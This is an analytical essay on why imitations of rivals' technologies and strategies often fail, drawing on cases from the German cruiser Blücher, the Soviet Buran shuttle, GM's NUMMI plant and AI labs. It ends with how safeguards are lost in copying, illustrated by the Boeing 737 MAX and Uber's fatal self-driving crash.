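Fisher wanted to replace battleships and armoured cruisers with a new type, the battlecruiser, which combined a battleship's guns with a cruiser's speed. The first battlecruisers, the Invincible class, each carried eight 12-inch guns. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its width, so one British shell weighed at least three times as much as one of Blücher's.

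The German parliament approved the money for Blücher on 26 May 1906, and Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order on 21 June. The shipyard began work in February 1907. By about then the Invincibles were nearly ready to launch, and the Germans learned what guns they carried. A redesign would have taken too long and cost far more than parliament had approved, so the yard built the ship as planned. Blücher entered service in October 1909, after the Invincibles, and was already out of date.

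The naval historian Aidan Dodson considers the German cruiser Blücher "overall a far better balanced design" than the British Invincible. Blücher's guns had a similar maximum effective range, and its armour was better. The loss of Invincible, which blew up under German fire at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, gives this view some support. But the German navy had wanted a ship to match the next British cruisers, and Blücher had far too little firepower for that. Germany built no more like it and turned to battlecruisers of its own.

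Blücher sank at the Battle of Dogger Bank on 24 January 1915. British battlecruisers hit and slowed it, and the German commander, Franz von Hipper, left it behind to save his battlecruisers. Estimates of the dead range from 747 to about 1,000. The sinking was a weak test of the design, because few ships of any kind would have survived alone against a squadron.

The Germans understood what they saw, but it was out of date, because a warship in service reflects decisions its builders made years earlier. Both navies made this worse by hiding what they were doing, and Germany went on calling Blücher an armoured cruiser partly to conceal how powerful it was. An AI lab runs a similar risk if it aims to match a rival's newest released model, since the rival is probably already training the next one. However, the delay is shorter for AI labs, and a lab can change its plans more easily than a shipyard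 can change a hull.

### Buran

Soviet officials had much better information about the Space Shuttle. The United States started the programme in 1972 and did not classify it. NASA predicted that the Shuttle would replace all existing rockets and make launches cheaper. Soviet analysts checked the figures and correctly judged that the promised number of flights and the cost of each one were unachievable, according to Fourmilab's review of *Energiya-Buran* (2007), a history by Bart Hendrickx and Bert Vis.

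Soviet officials then had to explain why the Americans were building the Shuttle. It was to lift 30 tons into orbit and, more strangely, bring 15 tons back. The officials reasoned that one of its main purposes must be to test large laser weapons in space, since engineers would have to bring these home for adjustment and send them up again. Some also feared that a Shuttle could dive into the atmosphere and drop nuclear bombs on Moscow.

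Soviet analysts wrongly assumed that the Americans knew what they were doing. Because NASA's sums made no sense, they concluded that the real purpose had to be secret. A simpler explanation was that NASA had been far too optimistic. Organisations often trust a rival's judgment in this way, just as a follower in an informational cascade assumes that those ahead of it had good reasons.

The suspicion had some basis, because the Pentagon had influenced the Shuttle's design. In *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*, Day discusses two published mission requirements, 3A and 3B, in connection with HEXAGON, an American spy satellite. Two Soviet scientists took these requirements as support for their theory that the Shuttle was meant for bombing. They were right that the military was interested in the Shuttle but wrong about the mission.

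The two scientists were Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze of the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Many people have claimed that their study, finished in March 1976, persuaded the Soviet leadership to build a shuttle. The Space Review calls this a myth, and Day cites Hendrickx's finding that the decision came five weeks before the study was finished. But Okhotsimsky had proposed the research in early 1975, according to The Space Review, and the institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, knew about it. Keldysh was one of the leaders who chose Buran, so he may have passed on some of the argument before the study was ready, though this is only a guess.

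The fear predated the study. Chertok, one of the senior designers behind Yuri Gagarin's flight, recalls in his memoirs, *Rockets and People*, that the Shuttle's enormous payload made the Soviet military suspicious. Both he and Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who led the work on the orbiter, suggest that Buran was a military project from the start. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, approved a specification in November 1976. The first aim it listed, according to buran.fr's *Purpose of the Buran shuttle*, was a military system to counter any American military use of space.

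The Soviet chief designers preferred to answer the American shuttle with smaller spacecraft, and many in the armed forces wanted a new family of simpler, disposable rockets. One design bureau offered Spiral, a spaceplane project that the government had halted years before, but officials rejected it because it was too unlike the shuttle. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the decree of 17 February 1976 required a craft that could lift 30 tons and bring back 20. This requirement makes some sense if officials did not know what the shuttle was for, since only a craft that could do everything the shuttle could would be a safe copy.

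The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, with help from the KGB, gathered American documents on the Shuttle's airframe, computers and engines, but Soviet engineers still could not copy everything. The Shuttle carried its main engines into orbit and brought them back for reuse. These engines burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen, a combination no Soviet rocket had used. According to Astronautix, the chief designer, Valentin Glushko, believed his engineers could build a powerful engine of this kind in time, but not a reusable one. They therefore put the main engines on Energia, a separate, disposable rocket.

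This let Energia launch other cargo too, but throwing away the main engines on every flight gave up much of the saving that a reusable craft was supposed to bring.

In some respects Buran improved on the original. Its liquid-fuel boosters could be shut off in flight, unlike the Shuttle's solid-fuel ones. Buran could also fly and land without a crew, whereas the Shuttle had needed one even on its first orbital flight in 1981. On 15 November 1988 Buran orbited the Earth twice and landed itself on a runway at Baikonur (Spitzmiller, *Book Review*).

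The Soviet space shuttle Buran flew only once. Its programme had cost 17.8 billion roubles, more than any other Soviet space project. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the craft had no clear purpose and its funding ran out after that flight. The Russian government suspended the programme in 1993, and in 2002 a hangar roof collapsed and destroyed the orbiter that had flown.

Buran had little to do even before the money ran out, though the break-up of the Soviet Union would probably have ended such an expensive project whatever its merits. Buran succeeded as engineering, but the reasons for copying the Shuttle were mistaken. The Shuttle had not made launches cheap, as NASA had said it would, and it never carried the American space weapons that Buran was built to counter.

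### How common is misreading?

These three cases cannot show that misreading is common, because they are famous for having gone wrong, and correct readings attract less attention. Meiji Japan studied Western armies well enough to defeat Russia's, yet most histories of the Russo-Japanese War give more space to what Europeans failed to learn from the war than to what Japan had learned before it.

It is also easy to find a historical example to support almost any argument, as Balck warned in 1908. He wrote that Austria came out of its 1859 war in Italy believing in brutal shock attacks, while Britain, after fighting the Boers, nearly denied that attacks could succeed at all. These look like two more misreadings, in opposite directions, but Balck's warning applies to them too, since he chose them to support his own argument.

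Foreign observers of the Russo-Japanese War had a mixed record. In Manchuria they described machine guns and open formations accurately, but mostly misjudged cavalry. At sea, Fisher was right about gunnery and, in Towle's view, about the value of speed, although Alfred Thayer Mahan, the most famous naval historian of the day, had drawn the opposite lesson about speed from the same war. But this was the foreign war that armies studied hardest. Modern War Institute's *Lessons Never Learned* describes how the US Army made far less effort to study the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, when it was dealing with a border crisis with Mexico. Studying a war so little limits both how much an army can misread and how much it can learn.

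These cases show that different errors need different remedies. Sending more observers to Manchuria would probably not have changed Kiggell's mind, but one good spy in the British Admiralty in 1905 might have kept Germany from building Blücher. Soviet officials would not have learned why NASA wanted the Shuttle by getting more American blueprints. Chinese analysts of American military AI face a similar difficulty when they try to infer motives from public documents.

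To estimate how often armed forces misread each other, a historian would need judgements recorded before the results were known. The sixteen French sets of lessons could be a starting point, since one could check how many of them proved right in 1914. The nearest equivalent for AI labs would be their internal assessments of rivals' models, which outsiders seldom see.

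## Why copies of complex systems fall short

An organisation can fully understand a rival's technology and still be unable to reproduce it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to match American aircraft carriers, whose purpose was no secret, and failed. Political scientists usually explain such failures by what a state needs in order to adopt the technology. Management researchers focus more on how the parts of the original depend on one another.

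### Money and organisation

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change enough to use it. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory and uses it to predict how far and how fast an innovation will spread.

The process starts at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when someone uses the innovation in a way that makes its full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, ally with its owner or stay neutral. The closest equivalent for chatbots was the release of ChatGPT, which showed Google and other developers how many people wanted one.

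The financial demand depends mostly on the unit price and on whether the technology has civilian uses. If it does, businesses will pay for much of its development. Larsen (2018) points out in *Power and Arms* that a low price also makes it easier to experiment. An army can try out a cheap rifle, but a single B-2 bomber costs between one and two billion dollars.

Organisational flexibility is harder to measure. Horowitz looked at how broadly an armed force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago the state last changed regime or lost a major war. He expected older organisations to be more rigid.

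| Money needed | Organisational change needed | What Horowitz's theory predicts | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few states adopt it, the first to do so keeps a long lead, and rich powers gain | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich powers gain, but the first adopter's lead is shorter | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible newcomers adopt it, established powers are at risk, and the lead is long | Suicide bombing |
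| Low | Low | It spreads quickly and nobody keeps a lead for long | None |

Battleships fell in the middle on both counts. According to Air University Press's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that the Dreadnought helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain because they had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major changes in how navies fought. Britain invented them in 1918, when the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so its officers saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they used carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own.

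Even when everyone knew the best use of an aircraft carrier, copying the Americans was difficult. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that a crew has to run the ship, launch and recover its aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. By his account, China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. It has made progress since, and in November 2025 it commissioned the Fujian, a carrier with electromagnetic catapults. Most navies never tried to copy the American carriers and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten them.

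The inventor of a technology can also lack the organisation to use it. Larsen describes how, between 1850 and 1880, the French navy was the first to develop shell guns and to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad and a mechanically powered submarine. It gained little from any of them because internal disagreements kept it from building them into its strategy.

The weak point of adoption-capacity theory is how it measures organisational flexibility. Spitzmiller objects that Horowitz never properly defines it, so a researcher can conclude that a state was flexible enough because it succeeded. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher would have to measure flexibility before knowing who succeeded. Age is an ambiguous guide to flexibility, because an old organisation may be rigid or may have survived by adapting well. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political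 scientists, thought size was a better guide, at least for terrorist groups.

Spitzmiller also complains that the theory leaves out how badly a state wants something. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite being among the poorest countries in the world. Horowitz's partial answer is that nuclear weapons became cheaper as knowledge spread, and that a state can pay for them gradually.

### Why complexity makes imitation harder

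Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that latecomers gain much less from research that others paid for than they did a century ago. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that being able to use this research gives latecomers an advantage. Once Germany knew what kind of ship the Dreadnought was, it built a comparable one and challenged British superiority at sea. In 2019, China was still struggling to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons.

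China had access to published science on stealth, an American F-117 stealth aircraft, and the results of espionage, according to Gilli and Gilli in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). This information was not enough, and Chinese industry also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software.

Small flaws matter more in a complex machine. The Diplomat gives the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter like the F-35. The F-35 has more than 300,000 parts. If every part were essential and each worked 99.9999% of the time, the whole aircraft would work only about 74% of the time. Most parts are less critical, but the calculation suggests why a manufacturer has to test for so long. Gilli and Gilli write in War on the Rocks that modern weapons need years of testing and refinement because extremely small mistakes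 can make a whole system fail. A spy who steals the final drawings probably won't learn from them why engineers rejected other designs.

Stealth fighters are an extreme case, though. Many weapons are simpler, and a copy doesn't have to match the original to be useful in a war.

A copied AI model works just like the original, unlike a copied fighter jet, so the argument about complexity applies much less to a lab that downloads a rival's model than to one that wants to build its own. Horowitz made a similar distinction in 2018. Training an advanced model takes a lot of expensive hardware, but the finished model is software, which spreads more easily and needs far less computing power to run than to train.

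### Electricity in the British and Russian armed forces

The difference between having a technology and using it well is especially large for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for decades and have uses almost everywhere. Horowitz thought that if commercial companies continued to drive progress in AI, it might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies can widen such gaps, because the armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

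One test case is the military use of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, not the electric death rays many people at the time expected. Armed forces took decades to put these technologies to full use. The US Navy could have started to adopt radio in 1899 but needed another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority on board. Armed forces also had trouble keeping skilled people. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

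Russia pioneered some military uses of electricity. It used electric mines in the Crimean War, and its mine school was good enough that Japan sent a delegation there in 1877. In 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. The Russian military also trained scientists and subsidised companies.

Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Britain had far more electrical engineers and used them to intercept German communications at sea.

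Ding and Dafoe checked whether Russia lagged behind Britain simply because it was poorer and worse organised. They looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia nearly kept up in this field. Its best submarines were as good as any foreign ones, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. This makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation, though the comparison covers only two countries and two technologies.

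If Ding and Dafoe are right, a ministry that has bought access to a good AI model is in roughly the position Russia was in when it had electric mines. It would still need many engineers to adapt the model to particular jobs, and they would matter more than a few star researchers. Ding and Dafoe's suggestion that the military effects of AI could take until around the 2050s to mature is less persuasive. It assumes that AI will take as long as electricity did, but an AI model, unlike a dynamo, can do some of the engineering needed to put it to use.

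### Why Japan's copy went deeper than Indonesia's

An organisation gains little from trained people unless it puts them in positions where they can use what they know. In Meiji Japan, a Western education helped officers reach the highest ranks, but in Cold War Indonesia, American training made no clear difference to officers' careers.

Laksmana argues that the depth of an emulation depends on both how foreign ideas arrive and how the armed force manages careers and education. Japan hired French, German and British trainers under commercial contracts, which let it control what they taught and adapt it to local needs. Because it promoted officers on merit, those with Western training rose and championed the new ideas. Its academies concentrated on military science and set competitive exams, so other senior officers could understand what the Western-trained officers were proposing. By the war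 with China in 1894–95, Western methods had spread through the whole army.

The United States trained Indonesian officers as part of its aid against communism, not to remake Indonesia's army. Indonesian military colleges stressed ideological unity and non-military duties, and officers valued higher courses for the connections they brought. Officers who returned from American courses therefore had no particular reason to use what they had learned. In the 1960s the army's doctrine stagnated, and the army applied American ideas inconsistently in major operations.

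Laksmana fairly calls his comparison a plausibility probe. Japan also had a stronger reason to change, because it faced Western powers that had colonised much of Asia, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of promotions and exams. But it makes Horowitz's vague idea of organisational flexibility somewhat more concrete, and researchers can check who gets promoted before they know who wins a war.

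### A model of linked choices

The Indonesian army copied the courses but not the careers that gave them value. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) studies this kind of problem with a mathematical model in which a strategy consists of N choices and the value of each choice depends on K others. The model leaves out scarce resources and retaliation by competitors, so complexity is the only obstacle to copying.

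Take N = 10, and suppose that each choice has two options, such as large or small stocks of spare parts. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strategies. Each choice contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the score of a strategy is the average of its ten contributions. The leader has found the best strategy. A copier gets each choice right with a probability of 90%, so it gets all ten right with a probability of

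0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

How much a mistake lowers the score depends on K. When K = 0, the choices do not affect one another. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, so the best strategy scores about 0.67. Getting one of the ten choices wrong replaces a 2/3 with a 1/3, which lowers the score by only 0.033, to about 0.63.

When K = 9, every contribution depends on all ten choices, so changing any one choice redraws all ten contributions at random. Each of the 1,024 strategies therefore has its own random score, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best scores roughly 0.8. A copier that gets nine choices right and one wrong can expect about 0.5, no better than a strategy picked at random.

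Most real cases fall in between. With K = 4, one mistake affects about five of the ten contributions, so it does roughly half as much damage as with K = 9.

A firm could ignore the leader and try to improve its own strategy one change at a time. With K = 0, this always leads to the best strategy. With K = 9, an average of about 93 strategies (1,024 / 11) can't be improved by any single change, and a typical one scores only about 0.64. Rivkin calls these strategies local peaks and found that firms in complex settings quickly get stuck on them.

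A copier does better if it can test its copy. If it has made exactly one mistake, it will find the leader's strategy by trying all ten single changes and keeping the best, because one of those changes undoes the mistake. About 39% of copiers make exactly one mistake, so testing raises the share of perfect copies from 35% to at least 74%, even with K = 9. But the tests have to be quick and accurate, and a company that needs a year to try one change will make little progress.

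The model is an exaggeration, since in practice a nearly correct copy of a good strategy is usually better than a random strategy. Still, it offers an explanation for why some successful strategies remain unmatched although anyone can study them, and why some leaders stay ahead after their competitors have adopted most of the important ingredients.

### General Motors and NUMMI

General Motors (GM) could study a rival's strategy unusually closely. In 1982 it closed a car plant in Fremont, California, notorious for strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. The plant reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture between GM and Toyota that Toyota managed. Most of the workers came from the old plant.

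*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that in 1987 NUMMI needed 19 hours of work to assemble a car, compared with 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and 31 at a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI had 45 defects per 100 cars, the same as Takaoka, while Framingham had 135. NUMMI employed largely the same people as the old Fremont plant, so the workers had evidently not been the problem there.

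GM's managers could walk around NUMMI and see how it differed from their own plants. Employees worked in small teams and kept few spare parts beside the line. Anyone who noticed a fault could pull a cord to call for help, and the line stopped if the team couldn't fix the fault in time. According to a 2010 episode of the radio programme This American Life, one GM manager was ordered to photograph every square inch of the plant and make his own look the same.

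GM tried to introduce the system at its plant in Van Nuys, also in California, with little success. Ernie Schaefer, who managed Van Nuys, told the programme that a visitor to NUMMI could see many differences but not the system that supported the plant. A cord is useful only if workers dare to pull it and someone then fixes the cause of the fault. At NUMMI, suppliers corrected bad parts and engineers changed designs that were hard to assemble. Van Nuys could not get the same response from the rest of GM, and its supervisors were used to keeping the line moving no matter what.

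The choices at NUMMI depended on one another. Keeping small stocks of parts saves money and exposes faults quickly if suppliers are reliable, but the line keeps stopping if they aren't. A plant that copied only the small stocks could therefore do worse than one that copied nothing.

Toyota itself had no such trouble in California. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) explains why a company can often repeat its own strategy when its rivals cannot copy it. The company's advantage over its rivals is greatest at moderate complexity, because anyone can copy a simple strategy and even the originator struggles to repeat a very intricate one. If Toyota got each linked choice right 99% of the time and GM 90%, then with ten choices Toyota would make a perfect copy about 90% of the time and GM about 35%. With 500 choices, even Toyota would succeed less than 1% of the time.

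GM did eventually learn from NUMMI. In the early 1990s, managers with experience of the joint venture helped GM set up a plant in Eisenach, in eastern Germany, and the plant ran well. The managers knew how the parts of the system fitted together, and at a new plant they could introduce them all at once.

### When a poor copy does better

Incomplete copies sometimes succeed. In *The power of imperfect imitation*, Posen, Lee and Yi (2013) simulated firms with a limited ability to copy the market leader. These firms did better than they would have as perfect imitators, and occasionally overtook firms that had been ahead of them.

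This result is compatible with Rivkin's, despite the apparent conflict, if we drop the assumption that the leader has found the best strategy. In the example with K = 9, a leader could easily be stuck on a local peak with a score of 0.7. A perfect copier would reach the same peak, where no single change would help. An imperfect copier would start at a different, lower point and might climb to a higher peak, provided it survived the low start and kept improving.

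The Toyota production system began partly as an imperfect copy. Eiji Toyoda, a member of the company's founding family, studied Ford's River Rouge plant in 1950. Toyota sold too few cars to use Ford's methods and could not afford Ford's large stocks and specialised machines, so its engineers had to work out how to make small batches cheaply. The Soviet shuttle Buran also improved on the American Space Shuttle in some respects, but it still had no useful mission.

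Still, Posen and colleagues found that imitators overtook the leader only occasionally. People remember the ones that did, such as Toyota, but their success is not a good reason to make mistakes on purpose.

### What can be lifted out of an AI lab

Some parts of an AI developer's work are easy to copy separately from the rest. A rival can copy a chatbot's price or a button for uploading documents without knowing how the model works. Some research methods are nearly as easy to copy. A lab that reads about DeepSeek's latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, can train one small model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Cheap tests like this let a copier recover from mistakes, and AI labs can run many more of them than car makers can. But a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one, and no lab can afford to repeat a full-sized training run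 for each choice it is unsure about.

In a large training run, the size of the model, the amount and mix of data, the settings that control how fast the model learns and the layout of the chips all affect one another. When DeepSeek trained V3, for example, it limited each token to parts of the model stored on at most four machines, because moving data between machines is slow. A lab with a faster network might lose quality by copying this limit and gain little speed in return. The lab could find this out only if it knew why DeepSeek had set the limit.

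Post-training, the stage after pretraining, depends on information from outside the model. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see which answers they like and where the model fails, and use this to improve the next version. A competitor with the same training method but few users would have to get this information another way, such as by paying people to rate answers or by distillation.

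Labs that copy the same rival will probably not all copy the same things. *When mimicry leads to divergence* (Balachandran and Clement, 2025) argues that a firm is less likely to copy a component that would interact with the rest of the firm very differently than it does at the rival, because the consequences are harder to predict. Google trains its models on chips it designs, so a method that a competitor has tuned for Nvidia's chips should be harder for Google to judge than for a lab that uses Nvidia's chips. If this is right, an outsider could guess which parts of a new model each lab will copy by looking at what the lab already has.

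Downloading a rival's model avoids many of these problems. The file contains the result of all the linked choices that went into training, so the new owner can run the model straight away without understanding any of them. To build a better one, however, it would need the data, the training code and people who know why the original developers made those choices.

The way a lab organises its research is probably the hardest thing to copy, since it affects nearly everything else and takes years to test. A company might copy a successful rival's small teams and few managers without having the computing budget or experienced staff that made those teams productive. Hiring some of the rival's researchers would help, as NUMMI's veterans helped at Eisenach. But if their new employer gives them no say over how it trains its models, it will gain little from them, just as Indonesia gained little from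 its American-trained officers.

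## Which safeguards are lost in copying and which are passed on

Safeguards are easier to lose in copying than most parts of a system, because a copy can work well without them until something goes wrong. But many safeguards do spread. For example, almost every new car in the world has seat belts.

### Four questions

Four questions help predict whether a lab or state that copies a capability will also copy its safeguards. We inferred these questions ourselves, and they are not an established test.

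| Question | Likely to spread | Likely to get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the safeguard? | Seat belts | A committee that can stop a release |
| Does the product work without it? | A car's brakes, which every driver needs | A smoke alarm |
| Does the adopter itself gain from it? | A guard that stops a factory's machines from breaking | A filter that protects people downstream |
| How much time or performance does it cost? | A warning light | Six months of tests before a launch |

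AI developers have many safeguards that get lost in copying. For example, a model distilled from a rival's answers can work well without the filters that the rival puts around its own model.

A safeguard's cost should be compared with what it saves, both for the company and for everyone else. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. The accident would cost the company $50 million and other people $200 million. On average, the safeguard saves the company $0.5 million a year (1% of $50 million), which is half its cost, so a company that considers only its own money will drop it. Counting everyone, it saves $2.5 million a year (1% of $250 million) and is worth having.

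If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year without the safeguard, a company that drops the safeguard still has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of avoiding the accident for ten years. About nine in ten such companies will therefore look cheaper to run than their careful rivals and just as safe, which is another example of Denrell's undersampling of failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines meant to burn up to 15% less fuel. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a completely new small aircraft was probably better. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. One analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost Boeing about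 $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. In August 2011 Boeing announced the re-engined 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing followed Airbus's approach with an airframe less suited to it. The 737 dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand, so it sits low. The previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To fit larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose pointed well above the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), engine thrust tended to push it up further, which could make the wings lose lift (a stall). Pilots also felt the control column slacken where regulations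 require a smooth response.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, but that version had several safeguards that the airliner's version lacked.

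| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Enough to put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Work through a procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, so a second reading was available. Boeing was also working from its own design. Rivkin's model suggests that a company can repeat its own work more reliably than a rival can, but that advantage helps only if the company tries to repeat the safe version.

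The gap between the two systems grew during development. MCAS on the 737 MAX was first designed to act only at high speed, in conditions rare on airline flights, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could act repeatedly.

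On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a high angle-of-attack reading after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed another 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

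The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew how to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know this.

Boeing played down MCAS in large part because it wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so between $200 million and nearly $400 million was at stake. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring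 "greater certification and training impact". In 2016 the company got the FAA's permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might need the training. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds.

Another safeguard disappeared by mistake. The 737 MAX should have warned pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the software tied this warning to an optional display, so the warning was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing noticed in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Meanwhile, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the warning as working. The aircraft flew normally without the warning, so pilots had no reason to suspect it was missing.

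The case fits three of the four questions well. Airlines could not see how many sensors MCAS used, the aircraft carried passengers for seventeen months without a fatal crash, and anything that led to simulator training was expensive. It fits the question about gain badly, because Boeing had a great deal to gain from safety. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Simulator training for Southwest would have cost $391 million, so it was worth paying for if it would have prevented a disaster that had more than about a 2% chance of happening. Boeing evidently thought the danger was much smaller than that.

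A safeguard can also be in a company's interest without being in the interest of the people who decide whether to keep it. Boeing's managers had more immediate concerns, such as the schedule. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for finishing on time.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other inquiries support its technical findings. Indonesia's accident investigators also criticised the reliance on one sensor, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if its engineers had fully understood MCAS. The accidents also had other causes, including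 the faulty refurbished sensor that the mechanic installed on the Lion Air aircraft and the incomplete log entry.

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS and, in a draft report, found no breach of its regulations. Boeing could leave out the tanker's safeguards partly because no rule clearly required them. Boeing later decided to make MCAS use both sensors and to keep it from activating repeatedly. It also recommended simulator training after all.

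### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber started working on self-driving cars largely because Google already had them. A rival with driverless taxis would not have to pay drivers, and Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider in 2016 that the technology was existential for his company. Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University and bought Otto, a start-up founded by former Google engineers. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. They settled in February 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

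Even with this help, Uber was far behind. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently and the roads differed, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it. Uber still hoped to start a driverless service in Arizona by the end of the year.

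Each Uber test car originally carried two employees, one at the wheel and one who watched the system's output and took notes. In autumn 2017 Uber cut this to one. The company said the second employee had not been there for safety, but some staff worried that operators would find it hard to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving alone.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

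The Uber car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

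With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her, so the system sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

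The delay probably mattered a great deal. At 43 miles per hour (19.2 metres per second), the car covered about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 metres per second,

or about 15 miles per hour. This is a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to act, but pedestrians are far more likely to survive at that speed.

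The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own computer was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with the braking switched on, varying Herzberg's movements slightly each time. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

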